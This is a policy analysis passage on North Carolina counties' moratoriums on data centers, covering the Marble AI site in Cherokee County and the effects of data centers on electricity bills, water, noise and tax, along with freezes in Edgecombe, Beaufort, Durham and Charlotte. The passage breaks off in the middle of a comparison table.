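Compute North never built anything at Belvoir, so Pitt County has only forecasts from the 2021 dispute. Cherokee County, at the far western tip of the state, has had a large facility for years. In 2018, Core Scientific opened a cryptocurrency mine at Marble, an unincorporated community east of Murphy. It finished converting the mine to AI computing in May 2026. Its tenant there is CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies.

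### The site

The mine took over a former thread factory that had employed up to 500 people, according to the Cherokee Scout, a local newspaper. Core Scientific's *Marble, North Carolina* gives a floor area of 250,000 square feet on a 70-acre campus. Public Radio East's *Cherokee County residents were upset about crypto mines* (2026) gives the size of the site as seven acres, closer to that of the building alone.

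Published figures for the site's power range from 65 to 117 megawatts, mostly because they measure different things. Core Scientific lists 117 megawatts of total capacity. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Marble NC* (2026), an entry in the research group's directory of data centers, gives 65 megawatts, the power available to the tenant's computers. The difference has to cover cooling, electrical losses and a margin for hot days. Core Scientific's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, shows a similar gap across the whole company, with about 920 megawatts for customers out of about 1,400 megawatts of utility capacity. Comparing two proposals requires knowing which figure each developer is using.

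At a constant 65 megawatts, the computers alone would use as much electricity in a year as 44,000 to 47,000 North Carolina households, more than three times the number of households in Cherokee County.

The conversion required much more than new computers. A conventional server rack draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, according to Core Scientific, while AI racks need 50 or more and increasingly exceed 100. Ordinary air cooling often can't remove that much heat. Epoch AI used satellite images and company disclosures to estimate the capital cost at $2.5 billion, or $38 million a megawatt. A figure that high almost certainly includes the chips, which CoreWeave owns.

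County commissioner Ben Adams obtained Core Scientific's site plans through a records request and found that they included more than 170 diesel generators, a large store of lithium batteries and tanks for 300,000 gallons of fuel, the Cherokee Scout reported in February 2026. State records released to Grist, an environmental news outlet, showed that the generators needed no air-quality permit because they counted as backup equipment.

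Cherokee County had its own freeze when the conversion began. The county has no zoning outside its two towns, but in October 2023 it paused new "high-impact" industries, including cryptocurrency mines. Core Scientific announced its plans for Marble the following June. The county manager told the Cherokee Scout that staff would check any permit application against the freeze. What happened next is unclear. Adams has accused the company of misrepresenting its intentions when it asked the county to lift restrictions. By early 2025 the freeze had lapsed without permanent rules to replace it.

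In January 2026 Adams asked the other commissioners to revive the freeze and add AI, but they took no action. The county attorney advised that a county gets only "one shot" at a moratorium. State law allows renewals, but only if the county has done the work it promised, and Cherokee's planning board had not produced its rules. *In Cherokee County, officials are racing to limit data centers* (Myers, 2026) reported in November that the county was still looking for a way to restrict data centers while another appeared to be on the way.

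### Electricity bills

Opponents of data centers often argue that everyone else's electricity bills will rise. The effect on bills depends on what the utility has to build and who pays for it.

A utility's rates must cover fuel, power plants, high-voltage transmission lines and local wires. For an investor-owned company such as Duke Energy, the state utilities commission approves a total for these costs, plus a return for investors, and divides it among classes of customers such as homes, shops and factories. Each class pays for fuel roughly in proportion to the electricity it uses. It pays for plants and transmission lines largely according to its share of demand during peak hours, because the utility has to build enough to meet that peak. The cost of a new plant is normally added to the total that all classes share, even if one customer's demand made the plant necessary.

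In a hypothetical case that leaves out fuel costs, a utility's existing customers have a peak demand of 1,000 megawatts, and its plants and lines cost $100 million a year. A data center would need another 100 megawatts. If the utility needs a new plant to supply it, the plant adds $20 million a year, twice the cost per megawatt of the existing system.

| Situation | Existing customers pay | Data center pays |
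| --- | --- | --- |
| The utility has spare capacity and builds nothing | $90.9 million | $9.1 million |
| It builds a plant and all customers share the cost | $109.1 million | $10.9 million |
| It builds a plant and the data center pays for it | $100 million | $20 million |
| It builds a plant, but the data center never opens or soon leaves | $120 million | Nothing |

The same data center can therefore cut other customers' share of these costs by 9 percent or raise it by 20 percent. Supporters tend to assume spare capacity, as Greenville Utilities did when it testified for the Belvoir mine, while opponents tend to assume a new plant.

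The recent evidence is also mixed. ThinkTennessee, a policy research group, found that rising electricity costs in Tennessee coincided with the arrival of new data centers, but called this a pattern, "not a cause-and-effect relationship," WPLN News reported. Utilities have also been paying more for fuel, storm repairs and replacement equipment, and the comparison can't separate those costs from the cost of serving data centers. Grist's guide, updated in February 2026, concluded that data centers were not yet the main cause of higher bills in most places, but that their effect varied widely by region.

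Planned projects are more concerning than the bills so far. North Carolina has at least 100 data centers, and companies have been proposing and building more in recent years, according to UNC Media Hub's *North Carolina’s data center boom is reshaping the state’s energy environment*. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Tennessee and a small part of western North Carolina, had requests from data centers for 11,000 megawatts in July 2025. Developers often approach several utilities about one project, so many of those requests will be dropped. Maggie Shober, a utility specialist, told WPLN News that the finances work only if data centers open at the size TVA planned for and stay open.

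One remedy is a separate class of rates for data centers. In May 2026, TVA was working on one that would make data centers pay for the demand they add, according to *PROACTIVELY PROTECTING LOCAL FAMILIES FROM RISING ENERGY COSTS* (Morgan, 2026). David Morgan is the executive of a Tennessee county where a company planned a data center, and he was writing to reassure residents before the rate existed. Such a rate would keep other customers from sharing the cost of a new power plant. Protecting them if the data center leaves would also require long contracts and minimum payments.

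Nobody appears to have measured the Marble mine's effect on electric bills. In 2021 county officials said there was none because Duke Energy supplied the mine directly, the Cherokee Scout reported. A direct connection spares neighbors the cost of bigger local wires and makes local overloads less likely, but the mine still uses the same power plants and transmission lines as Duke's other customers. On a system of Duke's size, the effect of one 100-megawatt site would be small and hard to detect. Public Radio East's report discussed Marble alongside TVA's plans for new lines, but TVA supplies Murphy's municipal utility. If Duke still serves Marble, those plans have little to do with the site.

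### What changes with a municipal utility

Greenville Utilities, which would have supplied Belvoir, belongs to the city. It buys its power through an agency owned by a group of eastern North Carolina towns, and the agency buys it from Duke Energy. Even if a freeze kept every new data center out of Pitt County, households there could still pay for Duke's new plants through the wholesale price.

A single data center could be very large compared with the rest of Greenville Utilities' system. If the utility built a substation for a data center that then closed, its remaining customers would have to cover the unpaid cost. Duke could spread a similar loss over millions of customers. The state utilities commission doesn't set a municipal utility's rates, so customers' protection depends on how long the data center's contract runs, how much it must pay if it uses less power than planned, and whether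 it leaves a deposit. A substation lasts for decades, but Compute North was going to sign a five-year agreement in Greenville, and it filed for bankruptcy eight months after the city council's vote.

A municipal utility also has some control over whether the project happens. TVA representatives told Cherokee's commissioners that local power companies make the decisions about serving cryptocurrency mines, the Cherokee Scout reported. In a second report in November 2026, Myers found commissioners and residents waiting for their local utility to answer questions about the possible new data center.

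### Water

The amount of water a data center needs depends mainly on how the heat from its computers leaves the building.

In open, or evaporative, cooling, warm water from the building flows through a tower, where some of it evaporates and carries heat away. The operator has to replace the water that evaporates. Minerals build up in the water that remains, so the operator also has to drain some of it regularly and add fresh water.

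In closed-loop cooling, the same liquid circulates through sealed pipes between the computers and outdoor radiators or chillers. The loop needs only an initial fill and occasional topping up. Closed-loop cooling usually uses more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in hot weather, and the fans that blow air over the radiators make noise.

The term "closed loop" can mislead, because many buildings have a sealed loop next to the computers that passes its heat to an open tower outside, where a lot of water evaporates. If a freeze or a permanent rule exempts closed-loop cooling, its wording has to cover the whole cooling system, including any outdoor tower.

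People at public hearings often cite a figure of 300,000 to 5 million gallons of water a day for a data center. WFAE's *Canton passes a 12-month moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mining* (2026), a report on a crowded hearing in another western town, gave it as the use of "a typical data center" and credited it only to "researchers." The figure can be checked from the heat that water removes as it evaporates. A gallon removes about 2.6 kilowatt-hours, so removing a megawatt-hour takes about 390 gallons. Operators also drain some water to control minerals, which brings the total to roughly 500 gallons per megawatt-hour.

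At that rate, 300,000 gallons a day would cool a data center running constantly at 25 megawatts, and 5 million gallons would cool one running at about 420 megawatts. Both figures are plausible for evaporative cooling, but the higher one describes a very large hyperscale site on a day when it relies entirely on evaporation. Neither applies to a building with dry, closed-loop cooling. Calling the whole range typical is misleading because the higher figure is about 17 times the lower one.

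Forecasts for closed-loop sites are far lower. The mayor's office in Lawrenceburg, Tennessee, expected a planned one to use 10,000 to 15,000 gallons a day, according to NewsChannel 5. The town's utility can treat up to 9 million gallons a day, so the data center would use less than 0.2 percent of that capacity. A site using 5 million gallons a day would use more than half. The Lawrenceburg figure is only a forecast, but it is plausible for a closed-loop system, where the staff's taps and toilets can account for much of the water use.

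The published water figures for Marble are incomplete. In 2025, county commissioner Cal Stiles said the site would use at least 5,000 gallons a day, about as much as 17 households use. Stiles was discussing a request for sewer service, so the figure may leave out water for cooling. Three wells on the site supply most of its water, and the president of the local water system said the state limits pumping to 12 hours a day.

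If Marble cooled all 65 megawatts by evaporation, it would need about 780,000 gallons of water a day, and each well would have to produce about 360 gallons a minute during its permitted hours. Most wells in the mountains produce far less. The site therefore probably relies mainly on dry cooling, and Adams's warning that it would use enough water to supply a town looks overstated. Readings from the wells would show how much water the site actually uses.

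Sewer service caused more trouble than water supply. Core Scientific asked the nearby town of Andrews to treat its wastewater. Stiles warned the town that the site could take up sewer capacity Andrews would need for housing or a new factory, and the town refused. Its mayor, James Reid, said the company had no environmental plan and would now have to install septic tanks. Greenville Utilities, a municipal utility in Pitt County that provides water, sewer service and electricity, could face the same choice.

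### Noise

Nobody has published sound measurements for Marble, before or after the conversion. The best evidence is local accounts of the cryptocurrency mine. Adams told WFAE (*In Murphy, North Carolina's western-most town, cryptomining noise prompts new regulations*, 2024) that the Marble mine was indoors, "wasn't near as loud" as another one in the county, and had caused few problems. The Cherokee Scout described the plant in 2024 as "normally loud" but less obtrusive than the county's open-air mines. When it shut down for the conversion, the sudden quiet startled one neighbor.

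The other mine, on Harshaw Road outside Murphy, is the source of most of the county's noise complaints. Its computers sit in metal shipping containers in a former cornfield, much as Compute North planned at Belvoir. WFAE reported that the mine could sound like a busy freeway even at a house a mile away. Adams, who lives a quarter of a mile away with mountains in between, could hear it from the front door on cold mornings. Cold air near the ground can bend sound back down and carry it farther than usual.

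One neighbor of the Harshaw Road mine took sound readings at home, and more than 30 percent of them exceeded 60 decibels. The National Park Service estimates the expected level in the area at about 41. Decibels are logarithmic, so a rise of 19 means about 80 times as much sound energy, which most people would hear as roughly four times as loud. A resident's own readings are weaker evidence than an engineer's survey, but a small meter error couldn't explain a gap this wide.

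People have sometimes attributed this noise to the wrong site. The version of Myers's public radio story that ran in the Cherokee Scout opens in Marble and goes straight on to the "steady electric hum," while the original places the hum in Murphy. The full coverage is evidence about open-air containers, but provides little evidence about a large enclosed building.

Marble's conversion could have made the site quieter or louder. Liquid cooling reduces the need for small, fast fans on the computers, but the heat still has to be released outside, usually through large fans or chillers. The generators add noise when the operator tests them, and many would run at once in a power outage.

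Developers' noise forecasts also need to be checked against the distance to nearby homes. At a meeting about another project, KBNW News reported, a developer's representative forecast 65 decibels at the road and 75 inside the fence, then told residents, "I don't think you're going to hear anything." But 65 decibels is a little louder than normal conversation and would exceed Pitt County's residential limit of 55. If the noise fell by six decibels with each doubling of distance, a house would have to be about three times as far from the machines as the road is for the noise there to drop to 55.

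Pitt's rule that equipment must be a quarter of a mile from any home would help a lot, though Adams heard the Harshaw Road mine from that distance. The enclosure and fans also affect the noise, and are easiest to control before construction. After the complaints, the owner of the Harshaw Road mine promised insulating walls and quieter, water-based cooling, but put up walls on only two sides, ABC 17 News reported. Cherokee's county attorney recommended against a noise ordinance and told residents that a new land-use ordinance would not affect the existing mines, according to the Cherokee Scout.

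### Jobs and property tax

Adams estimated that the Marble site employed about 10 to 15 people as a cryptocurrency mine. Stiles expected 40 to 50 after the conversion, which is still a tenth or less of the thread factory's peak workforce. Construction brings more jobs for a year or two.

Larger forecasts need an explanation of where the jobs would come from. In Stokes County, north of Winston-Salem, a developer forecast 250 to 500 jobs and $20 million to $40 million a year in county tax. The Assembly reported that the developer had not named a tenant or explained either figure when the commissioners approved the rezoning. Jobs at a data center also grow much more slowly than its power demand, because a small crew can look after a great many computers.

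The case for tax revenue is stronger, but Marble's record so far doesn't prove it. In 2023, Core Scientific paid Cherokee County $362,296, made up of $271,677 on equipment and other personal property and $90,619 in property taxes. Public Radio East reported that the county received $268,000 in 2024 and that revenue dropped steeply in 2025, mostly because of the construction. The 2024 figure is so close to the 2023 tax on equipment that it may leave out the land and buildings. If so, revenue fell little or not at all from 2023 to 2024.

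These sums come from a cryptocurrency mine, and the AI equipment is worth far more. Property worth $2.5 billion, Epoch AI's estimate, would bring in $12.5 million a year at an assumed county tax rate of 0.5 percent. That is about 35 times what the site paid in 2023. CoreWeave received the full installation in May 2026, and North Carolina counties value business equipment as of 1 January, so the full installation should first count in the 2027 assessment.

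The actual tax bill depends on how the county values the equipment. Its tax assessor, Teresa Ricks, said in 2026 that the office was working with a contractor to appraise data centers and their contents. The usual method starts with what the equipment cost and subtracts depreciation. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the state code's *Assessment of real property; data centers* requires a version of this method for data center fixtures, deducting "physical, functional, and economic depreciation" from their replacement cost. Economic depreciation is large for AI chips because a newer model can make a working chip much less valuable within a few years.

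If $2 billion of Marble's $2.5 billion were equipment that lost a fifth of its original value each year, the county's revenue would fall from $12.5 million in the first year to $4.5 million in the fifth, unless CoreWeave bought new machines. Equipment also made up most of a planned $10 billion data center that the West Virginia State Treasurer's Office analyzed, with $6 billion in server-related equipment.

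Companies can also contest the valuation. Kroll's *Valuing AI Servers* estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the recorded cost of advanced AI servers is "soft costs," which are not part of the physical machine. Some places may exempt these costs from property tax. Kroll calculates that a 40 percent deduction on a $1 billion investment taxed at 1.5 percent would save the owner $6 million in the first year. Kroll sells valuation advice to companies, so it has an interest in finding deductions, but a small county should expect such arguments.

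Challenges can sharply reduce a data center's assessment, as they have in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Settlements between data center owners and local school districts there cut three assessments by 29, 34 and 68 percent, according to *Assessor’s Office Defends Higher Data Center Assessments at Appeal Hearings* (Citizen Newspaper Group). In other cases, the county assessor sent staff to defend the values at hearings, and the reductions were minor, according to *Assessor’s Office Defends Higher Data Center Assessments at Appeal Hearings* (Cook County Assessor’s Office, 2026). The office was describing its own success, but the contrast suggests that a specialist appraiser, which Cherokee has paid for, is worth the money.

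Data center supporters' best example is Loudoun County, Virginia, where data centers have added billions of dollars to the commercial tax base, according to Central Pines Regional Council (2026), which advises local governments in the Raleigh and Durham area. Loudoun has a huge cluster of data centers whose owners replace equipment at different times, so its revenue is steadier than a county could expect from one site. North Carolina also exempts data centers from sales tax on electricity and related equipment, which leaves property tax as the main local gain. A county with a single large data center would be unwise to commit its first year's revenue to permanent expenses such as teachers' salaries.

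## Edgecombe and Beaufort: freezes in neighboring counties

Two neighboring counties froze new data centers in the months before Pitt County's commissioners voted. Edgecombe County, to the northwest, adopted a two-year freeze in August 2026 after a dispute over one very large project. Beaufort County, to the east, adopted a one-year freeze in early October, about two weeks before Pitt's vote.

### The Kingsboro proposal

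A company called Energy Storage Solutions offered to buy more than 100 acres of county-owned land in Edgecombe's Kingsboro Business Park for a hyperscale data center. Most of the detailed reporting on the dispute comes from Sound Rivers, an environmental advocacy group that opposed the project. Its main source was its own Katey Zimmerman, who monitors the Tar and Pamlico rivers and sat on the county's advisory committee. The group's dates and vote counts are probably reliable, but its explanations of why things happened warrant more caution.

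Sound Rivers has given different figures for the size of the project. In March 2026, its *Momentum growing for data center resistance* (2026) gave 900 megawatts and $19 billion, while later posts gave 300 megawatts. The smaller figure may belong to an earlier plan for Tarboro, the county seat. Energy Storage Solutions appears to have been behind that plan too, and the town council rejected it in 2025.

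The price also fits the larger figure better. TMC Insight's *Energy Storage Solutions Drops $19.2 Billion North Carolina Data Center* (2026), from a technology trade site, gives a price of $19.2 billion, which is $21 million a megawatt if the project was 900 megawatts and $64 million if it was 300. Epoch AI's estimate for Marble was $38 million a megawatt. At 900 megawatts, Kingsboro would have needed six times as much power as the mine proposed at Belvoir.

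The best argument for the project was tax revenue. At an assumed county tax rate of 0.5 percent, $19.2 billion of taxable property would bring in $96 million in its first year, before the equipment lost value. Edgecombe has a little under 50,000 residents, so that is nearly $2,000 per person. But the revenue depended on the company being able to build the project, and as of June 2026 it still had not given the commissioners an application, a full proposal or proof of funding.

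### The residents' group and the committee

Opponents formed a group called Edgecombe Neighbors for Data Center Accountability. Some, including Jim Wrenn, had taken part in Kingsboro residents' 1995 campaign against a planned slaughterhouse that would have processed 30,000 hogs a day. Members began speaking regularly at commissioners' meetings before the land sale was on the agenda. The Belvoir parents, by contrast, had only two weeks between the mailing of the first notices and the permit hearing.

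The commissioners responded with a public survey and an advisory committee. County manager Eric Evans asked Zimmerman to join the committee, along with a founder of the residents' group and two other local people, at least one of whom spoke against the project. Members of the group were uneasy about serving alongside people with a financial interest in a data center.

Evans presented the committee's report on Monday 22 June, according to Sound Rivers' *Data Center report delivered to Edgecombe commissioners* (2026). The recommendation with the most support was a ban on hyperscale data centers. Zimmerman said that the technology and the state's rules were not yet advanced enough to protect communities. Evans advised the commissioners to go through the research before making any decisions about data centers.

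At the same meeting, Kingsboro resident Janice Bullock presented a petition with 1,600 signatures against data centers, equal to about 3 percent of the county's population. That is a large number for a local land-use dispute, but it doesn't measure how many residents wanted the tax revenue.

### The withdrawn offer and the two-year freeze

Energy Storage Solutions withdrew its offer in the second week of July. Zimmerman gave the residents all the credit in Sound Rivers' *Developer withdraws offer for data-center land purchase* (2026). TMC Insight attributed the decision to delays, local resistance and investor concerns, and reported that the commissioners voted to return the company's deposit.

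These explanations are compatible, because opposition causes delays, which investors dislike. But a company that had shown no proof of funding after months of discussion might have failed anyway. The county also didn't need a freeze to stop this project, because it owned the land and the commissioners could decline to sell it.

A freeze matters more for private land, where the county can't block a data center by refusing to sell the site. On 3 August the commissioners adopted a two-year freeze by a vote of 5-0, with two of the seven members absent, according to Sound Rivers' *Edgecombe Co. passes 2-year data center moratorium* (2026). A few people, including Zimmerman, spoke at the hearing, and the commissioners voted without discussion.

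The freeze was a compromise between the ban that the committee preferred and Evans's advice to wait. Zimmerman said it would give the county time to rewrite its development rules, and that the legislature might change the state's restrictions on down-zoning before the freeze ended. Rewriting the rules is a much better legal justification, because a freeze may last only as long as the county needs to deal with the problem, and Edgecombe's commissioners don't control the legislature. A developer could also argue that two years is too long for a county whose committee had already collected the research. The county's best answer would be a detailed schedule for turning that research into rules.

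### Beaufort County's one-year freeze

Beaufort's commissioners postponed the vote on their freeze from 14 September to 5 October to give residents more time to comment (Weston, *Vote on proposed one-year data center moratorium in Beaufort County postponed*, 2026). They then approved the freeze so that the county could study the effects of data centers, particularly heavy electricity use and noise from cooling systems (Weston, *Beaufort County approves one-year moratorium on data center developments*, 2026).

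A county can do much more about noise than about electricity. A year is a reasonable time to write noise and distance rules like Pitt's. A county can also limit the size of a data center, but it can't decide who pays for a new power plant.

The postponement gave residents three more weeks to comment and any developer three more weeks to file an application. If Pitt's commissioners held their hearing on 16 November and then allowed a similar delay, they would vote on 7 December.

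### Farmville and Greene County

Residents asked Greene County's commissioners for a freeze in August 2026, and one suggested a pause of 12 to 24 months, Neuse News reported. Speakers mentioned a possible project near Burnett Road and asked about utility capacity, cooling water and pollution from backup generators. There is no sign that the commissioners later voted on a freeze, and it is unclear whether Farmville adopted the one it had discussed.

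At the same meeting, Greene's commissioners accepted an $890,000 offer for an industrial park from a developer who planned to build about 74 homes there. Nothing connects the sale to data centers, but it is another example of the control a county has over land it owns. The commissioners don't have that control over the Burnett Road site if it is privately owned.

### Whether a freeze sends developers next door

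Developers usually compare several sites before buying land. If one county stops accepting applications for a year, a developer can wait, give up or move to another site. Moving is easiest when the other county has similar transmission lines and no freeze. If Pitt adopted its freeze, Greene County would be an obvious place to check whether developers were moving.

The clearest evidence would be a case where a county adopted a freeze while a developer was pursuing a site there, and the developer then applied in a neighboring county. No such case has been well documented in North Carolina. The move from Tarboro to Kingsboro comes closest, if the same company was behind both plans, but it followed a refusal rather than a freeze, and both sites were in the same county.

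Other cases have simpler explanations than displacement. Laissle (2026), in *Yadkinville data center projects not affected by county moratorium*, reported that two projects in the town of Yadkinville were still moving forward after Yadkin County adopted a two-year freeze. They were already under way, and the county's freeze did not apply inside the town.

Rowan County and its county seat, Salisbury, also took different paths. Carolina Public Press (2026) reports that the county adopted a one-year freeze in April 2026 and that in June the city changed its rules, at a developer's request, to let companies apply to build data centers there. Its account does not suggest that the freeze led the developer to choose Salisbury.

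Halifax County, on Edgecombe's northern border, approved an agreement with Quiet Data Centers Halifax about six weeks after Edgecombe's freeze. Martin's *With data center EDA approved, board now eyes hearing on moratorium* describes it as an amended economic development agreement, so the county had probably been dealing with the company for some time. The board then turned to a hearing on a freeze of its own, so a county can evidently support a project it has negotiated while trying to keep out others.

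Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, doubts that local freezes have much practical effect. In *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*, an article in the foundation's Carolina Journal, Sanders argued that few places have enough power, transmission capacity, water and suitable land for a large data center. Sanders said a freeze in one of those places could delay a project or push it into a neighboring jurisdiction. On this view, displacement is rare because most counties that adopt a freeze had no viable project.

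Business groups worry that freezes could discourage investment more broadly. Gary Salamido, head of the North Carolina Chamber, told Carolina Journal that freezes "send a message" to investors even when they block nothing, because companies look for places with predictable rules. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Carolina Public Press that a freeze signals that an area is "closed for business" to other industries as well. Diorio said data centers contributed more than $1.3 billion in state and local taxes in North Carolina in 2024. That averages up to about $14 million for each of the 93 or more data centers operating in the state, though a few very large sites probably account for much of the total.

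Two Republican state representatives, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, warned that the projects would go to Virginia or Georgia rather than the next county, taking jobs and tax revenue with them. That is plausible for a company choosing among states, but none of these critics named a company that had left because of a freeze. TradesmenUp (2026), a staffing firm, cited industry data showing a record 7,481 megawatts under construction in the largest markets in the first half of 2026, but that figure doesn't show whether companies moved away from places with freezes or had never planned to build in them.

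The evidence is better that freezes spread from one place to the next. After the town of Cary adopted an 18-month pause, neighboring Raleigh began drafting a six-month pause, according to Holiday and Chen's *On the heels of Cary's adopted data center moratorium, Raleigh City Council* (2026). Hillsborough adopted a two-month freeze after the surrounding county passed its own, even though no developer had approached the town and nobody spoke at its hearing. Pitt's vote came soon after Beaufort's, which fits this pattern, but Weston attributed the vote to residents' lobbying, not to the neighboring counties' actions.

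This copying makes displacement harder to detect, because a developer leaving one county may find a freeze in the next one too. It also gives a county without a freeze a reason to adopt one even if it has no applications. Edgecombe's freeze should last until August 2028 and Beaufort's until October 2027. A one-year freeze adopted by Pitt in November 2026 would end in November 2027, nine months before Edgecombe's, so Pitt would need its new rules ready by then.

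A project that moved out of Pitt could still affect Pitt residents. Greenville takes its drinking water from the Tar River, which flows through Edgecombe first. In March, opponents of the Kingsboro project asked whether the river and Rocky Mount's treatment plants could supply it with water, and what its wastewater might contain. Pitt's commissioners would have no vote on a project upstream.

A statewide freeze would remove developers' incentive to move between counties, but not their incentive to leave the state. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group, recommends statewide or regional freezes as well as local ones. A 2026 bill in the North Carolina House would have halted permits for data centers of 100 megawatts or more for two years, but it never got past the Rules Committee. Lawmakers repealed the sales tax exemption for data centers' electricity but kept the industry's other exemptions.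 The repeal applies in every county, so it gives developers no reason to prefer one over another.

### How many North Carolina freezes there are

Counts of the state's freezes vary because they cover different dates and kinds of measures. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) surveys freezes across the country and lists them by state. The National League of Cities' tracker also counts proposals (Route Fifty, *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*, 2026). GatherGov (2026), a company that analyzes public meeting records, counts places that have begun a formal process.

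| Source | Date in 2026 | North Carolina count | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bommarito | End of April | 19 measures, 13 in force | Data centers and cryptocurrency mines, including one permanent ban |
| National League of Cities, in Route Fifty | August | At least 10 places | Freezes that places had at least proposed |
| Carolina Journal | August | More than 30 local governments | Temporary halts since February |
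| North State Journal, in TradesmenUp | Early September | 14 counties and 20 municipalities | Data center freezes |
| GatherGov | January to early September | 39 places | Places in a formal process |

Bommarito's count is the easiest to check because the state list, *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026), gives each measure's date, length, legal basis and status. Five of the 19 measures had already expired or been replaced by permanent rules, and all five dealt with cryptocurrency mines. Another, in Watauga County, was still pending. The 13 in force were Clay County's permanent ban and 12 temporary freezes, five in counties and seven in cities and towns.

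The list also cites a news report from 17 December 2025 for the Gates County freeze, whose date is disputed. That would put the end of the freeze in mid-December 2026, so it would still have been in force when Pitt's commissioners voted.

The April count is now far too low. A companion page, *Known gaps and limitations*, says the data omit later changes until the next release, and both Edgecombe and Beaufort acted after April. The North State Journal's count rose from 28 local governments to 34 between early August and early September. Beaufort's freeze came later, but some shorter freezes have since reached their planned end dates, so the number in force in December could be higher or lower than 34.

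## Durham and Charlotte: what a freeze covers and how long it lasts

The ordinances counted as freezes differ widely in what they cover and how long they last. The city of Durham and Durham County both have freezes that run until May 2027, but a developer could apply to build a 90,000-square-foot data center under the county's freeze and not under the city's. Charlotte's freeze began as a 150-day pause and is now due to last more than 16 months. Pitt County's draft has not appeared publicly, and Weston's report mentions no exemptions, so these ordinances show what Pitt's commissioners could choose, but not what they proposed.

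### Durham County's exemption for smaller buildings

Durham County's commissioners voted four to one on 24 August 2026 to adopt a nine-month freeze. According to WFAE's *Durham County joins a growing list of areas* (2026), it does not apply to data centers that are smaller than 100,000 square feet, use closed-loop cooling and have no diesel backup generators. Jones, Durham's deputy county manager, mentioned only the size limit, and the county's *Board of County Commissioners Regular Session Highlights from August 24, 2026* (2026) says the board approved the freeze "with modifications" but does not list them. But INDY Week, a local newspaper, also reported all three conditions, so they are probably in the ordinance.

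The main reason for the exemption was Research Triangle Park, a business and research campus with nearly 400 companies, many of which rely on data processing. Jones wrote that the board had considered covering all data centers but worried about holding back companies that wanted to build or expand smaller ones. The county's tax office listed 14 data centers, only three of which were over the limit. The largest, Dell's, has about 293,000 square feet, while one belonging to the agriculture company Syngenta has about 3,000.

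Supporters told the board that the exemption would help a narrow set of companies already developing new campuses. Frank Muraca, a policy researcher who tracks the state's freezes, told INDY Week that most places that had adopted one had no active data center project. Durham County had projects, so a complete freeze would have affected them immediately.

Sound Rivers' *Riverkeeper* (2026) reports that 61 of 63 speakers at the hearing wanted the exemption removed. Some asked for a 32-month moratorium with no exemptions, according to ABC11's *Durham County leaders weigh data center moratorium with exemptions through 2027* (2026). Coffey's *Durham residents call for stricter data center pause* (2026) reports that some returned on 8 September to ask again, but the commissioners did not discuss a change.

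Commissioner Nida Allam voted no because of the exemption. Allam argued that a nine-month delay would cost a company only money, while damage to people's health and finances could last a lifetime. Allam also worried that developers would disguise data centers as general industrial buildings. Durham's land-use rules do not list data centers as a use, and planning director Sara Young said some approved buildings had become data centers without staff having a record of it, though developers may not have hidden this on purpose. Pitt County has less of this problem because its ordinance has listed large data centers as a use since 2021. All five Durham commissioners supported Allam's amendment asking companies to disclose their water and fuel use, but it is unclear whether Durham County can enforce it.

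Samantha Krop, who monitors the Neuse River for Sound Rivers, said the commissioners seemed to have written the exemption for two projects already in the works. Krop also objected that closed-loop systems leak, citing an article that says losing a quarter of the water each month is not uncommon. Even at that rate, a loop holding 50,000 gallons would lose only about 400 gallons a day, roughly what a household or two uses. Krop's more serious objection is that the water can contain corrosion inhibitors and biocides that treatment plants don't fully remove.

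Haw River Assembly, another river group, argued in *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption* that floor area is a poor measure of a data center's effects. Its example, a 99,000-square-foot building with evaporative cooling, would fail the closed-loop condition. The group also warned that a developer could split a campus into several buildings, each just under the limit. That objection is harder to answer, because none of the published accounts explains whether the county would combine the floor area of buildings on one site.

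The group wanted limits based on water and electricity instead. Those would track the effects much better, but floor area is easier to check. At the August meeting, Larissa Williamson said the county had no power to enforce limits on electricity use and would struggle to confirm that operators stayed within the amount they had certified.

### What Charlotte kept building

Charlotte's council unanimously approved its freeze on 8 June 2026. The staff slides for a committee meeting a week earlier listed four data center projects in progress:

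| Project | Data center floor area | Expected power | Status under the freeze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AREP Powerhouse | 1,250,100 sq ft | 300–500 MW | Exempt |
| Digital Moore's Chapel | 2,340,000 sq ft | 400 MW | Exempt |
| Digital Uptown | 165,000 sq ft | 12 MW | Exempt |
| American Tower | Up to 40,000 sq ft | 3 MW | Paused |

The freeze therefore paused less than half a percent of the power developers already planned to use. The two hyperscale projects were exempt because the council had approved rezonings for them in 2023 and 2025, which gave the owners vested rights. The Uptown project needed no rezoning and was already going through permitting.

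The council could have stopped the American Tower project without a freeze by refusing to rezone the land, which was zoned for houses. Axios' *Charlotte City Council to finally debate data centers freeze* (2026) called the project one of the rare cases in which a data center needed the city's approval, and reported that a petition against it had nearly 5,000 signatures. The freeze matters more for projects not yet proposed, on land where the council would have no vote.

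Charlotte's exemption for pending projects seems to have been broader than state law requires. Deputy city manager Alyson Craig said in *Charlotte City Council inches closer to 150-day data center moratorium* (Montes Lara, 2026) that any project with a full set of construction plans submitted before the freeze would be exempt. The city's slides also listed all "complete applications for development approvals" as exempt under state law. But among applications still awaiting a decision, the statute exempts only complete ones for special use permits and subdivision plats accepted for review before the call for a hearing. A county that wanted its freeze to cover more projects could exempt only those the statute lists.

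The freeze changed nothing for people living near the exempt sites. City staff expected one data center under construction near University Place to use up to 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns* (2026). Antoinette Mingo, who lives less than two miles from a site on University City Boulevard, told the Charlotte station WSOC-TV that there had been little chance to learn about the project before the city approved it in 2023.

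City of Charlotte staff also proposed exempting data centers that mainly support the internal operations of a business, hospital, government body or similar organization, as long as they do not sell data processing to outside users as a main service. Sustain Charlotte, a local environmental group, similarly wanted the freeze to cover sites where data storage and processing are the primary use of the land.

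### An 80,000-square-foot project under three kinds of freeze

In a hypothetical case, a developer with no earlier approvals wants to build an 80,000-square-foot data center. Whether the developer can apply depends on the cooling, the generators and the customers:

| Type of project | Durham County | Charlotte, with the staff's exemption | A freeze on all data centers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells computing to outside customers, with closed-loop cooling and no diesel | Can apply | Paused | Paused |
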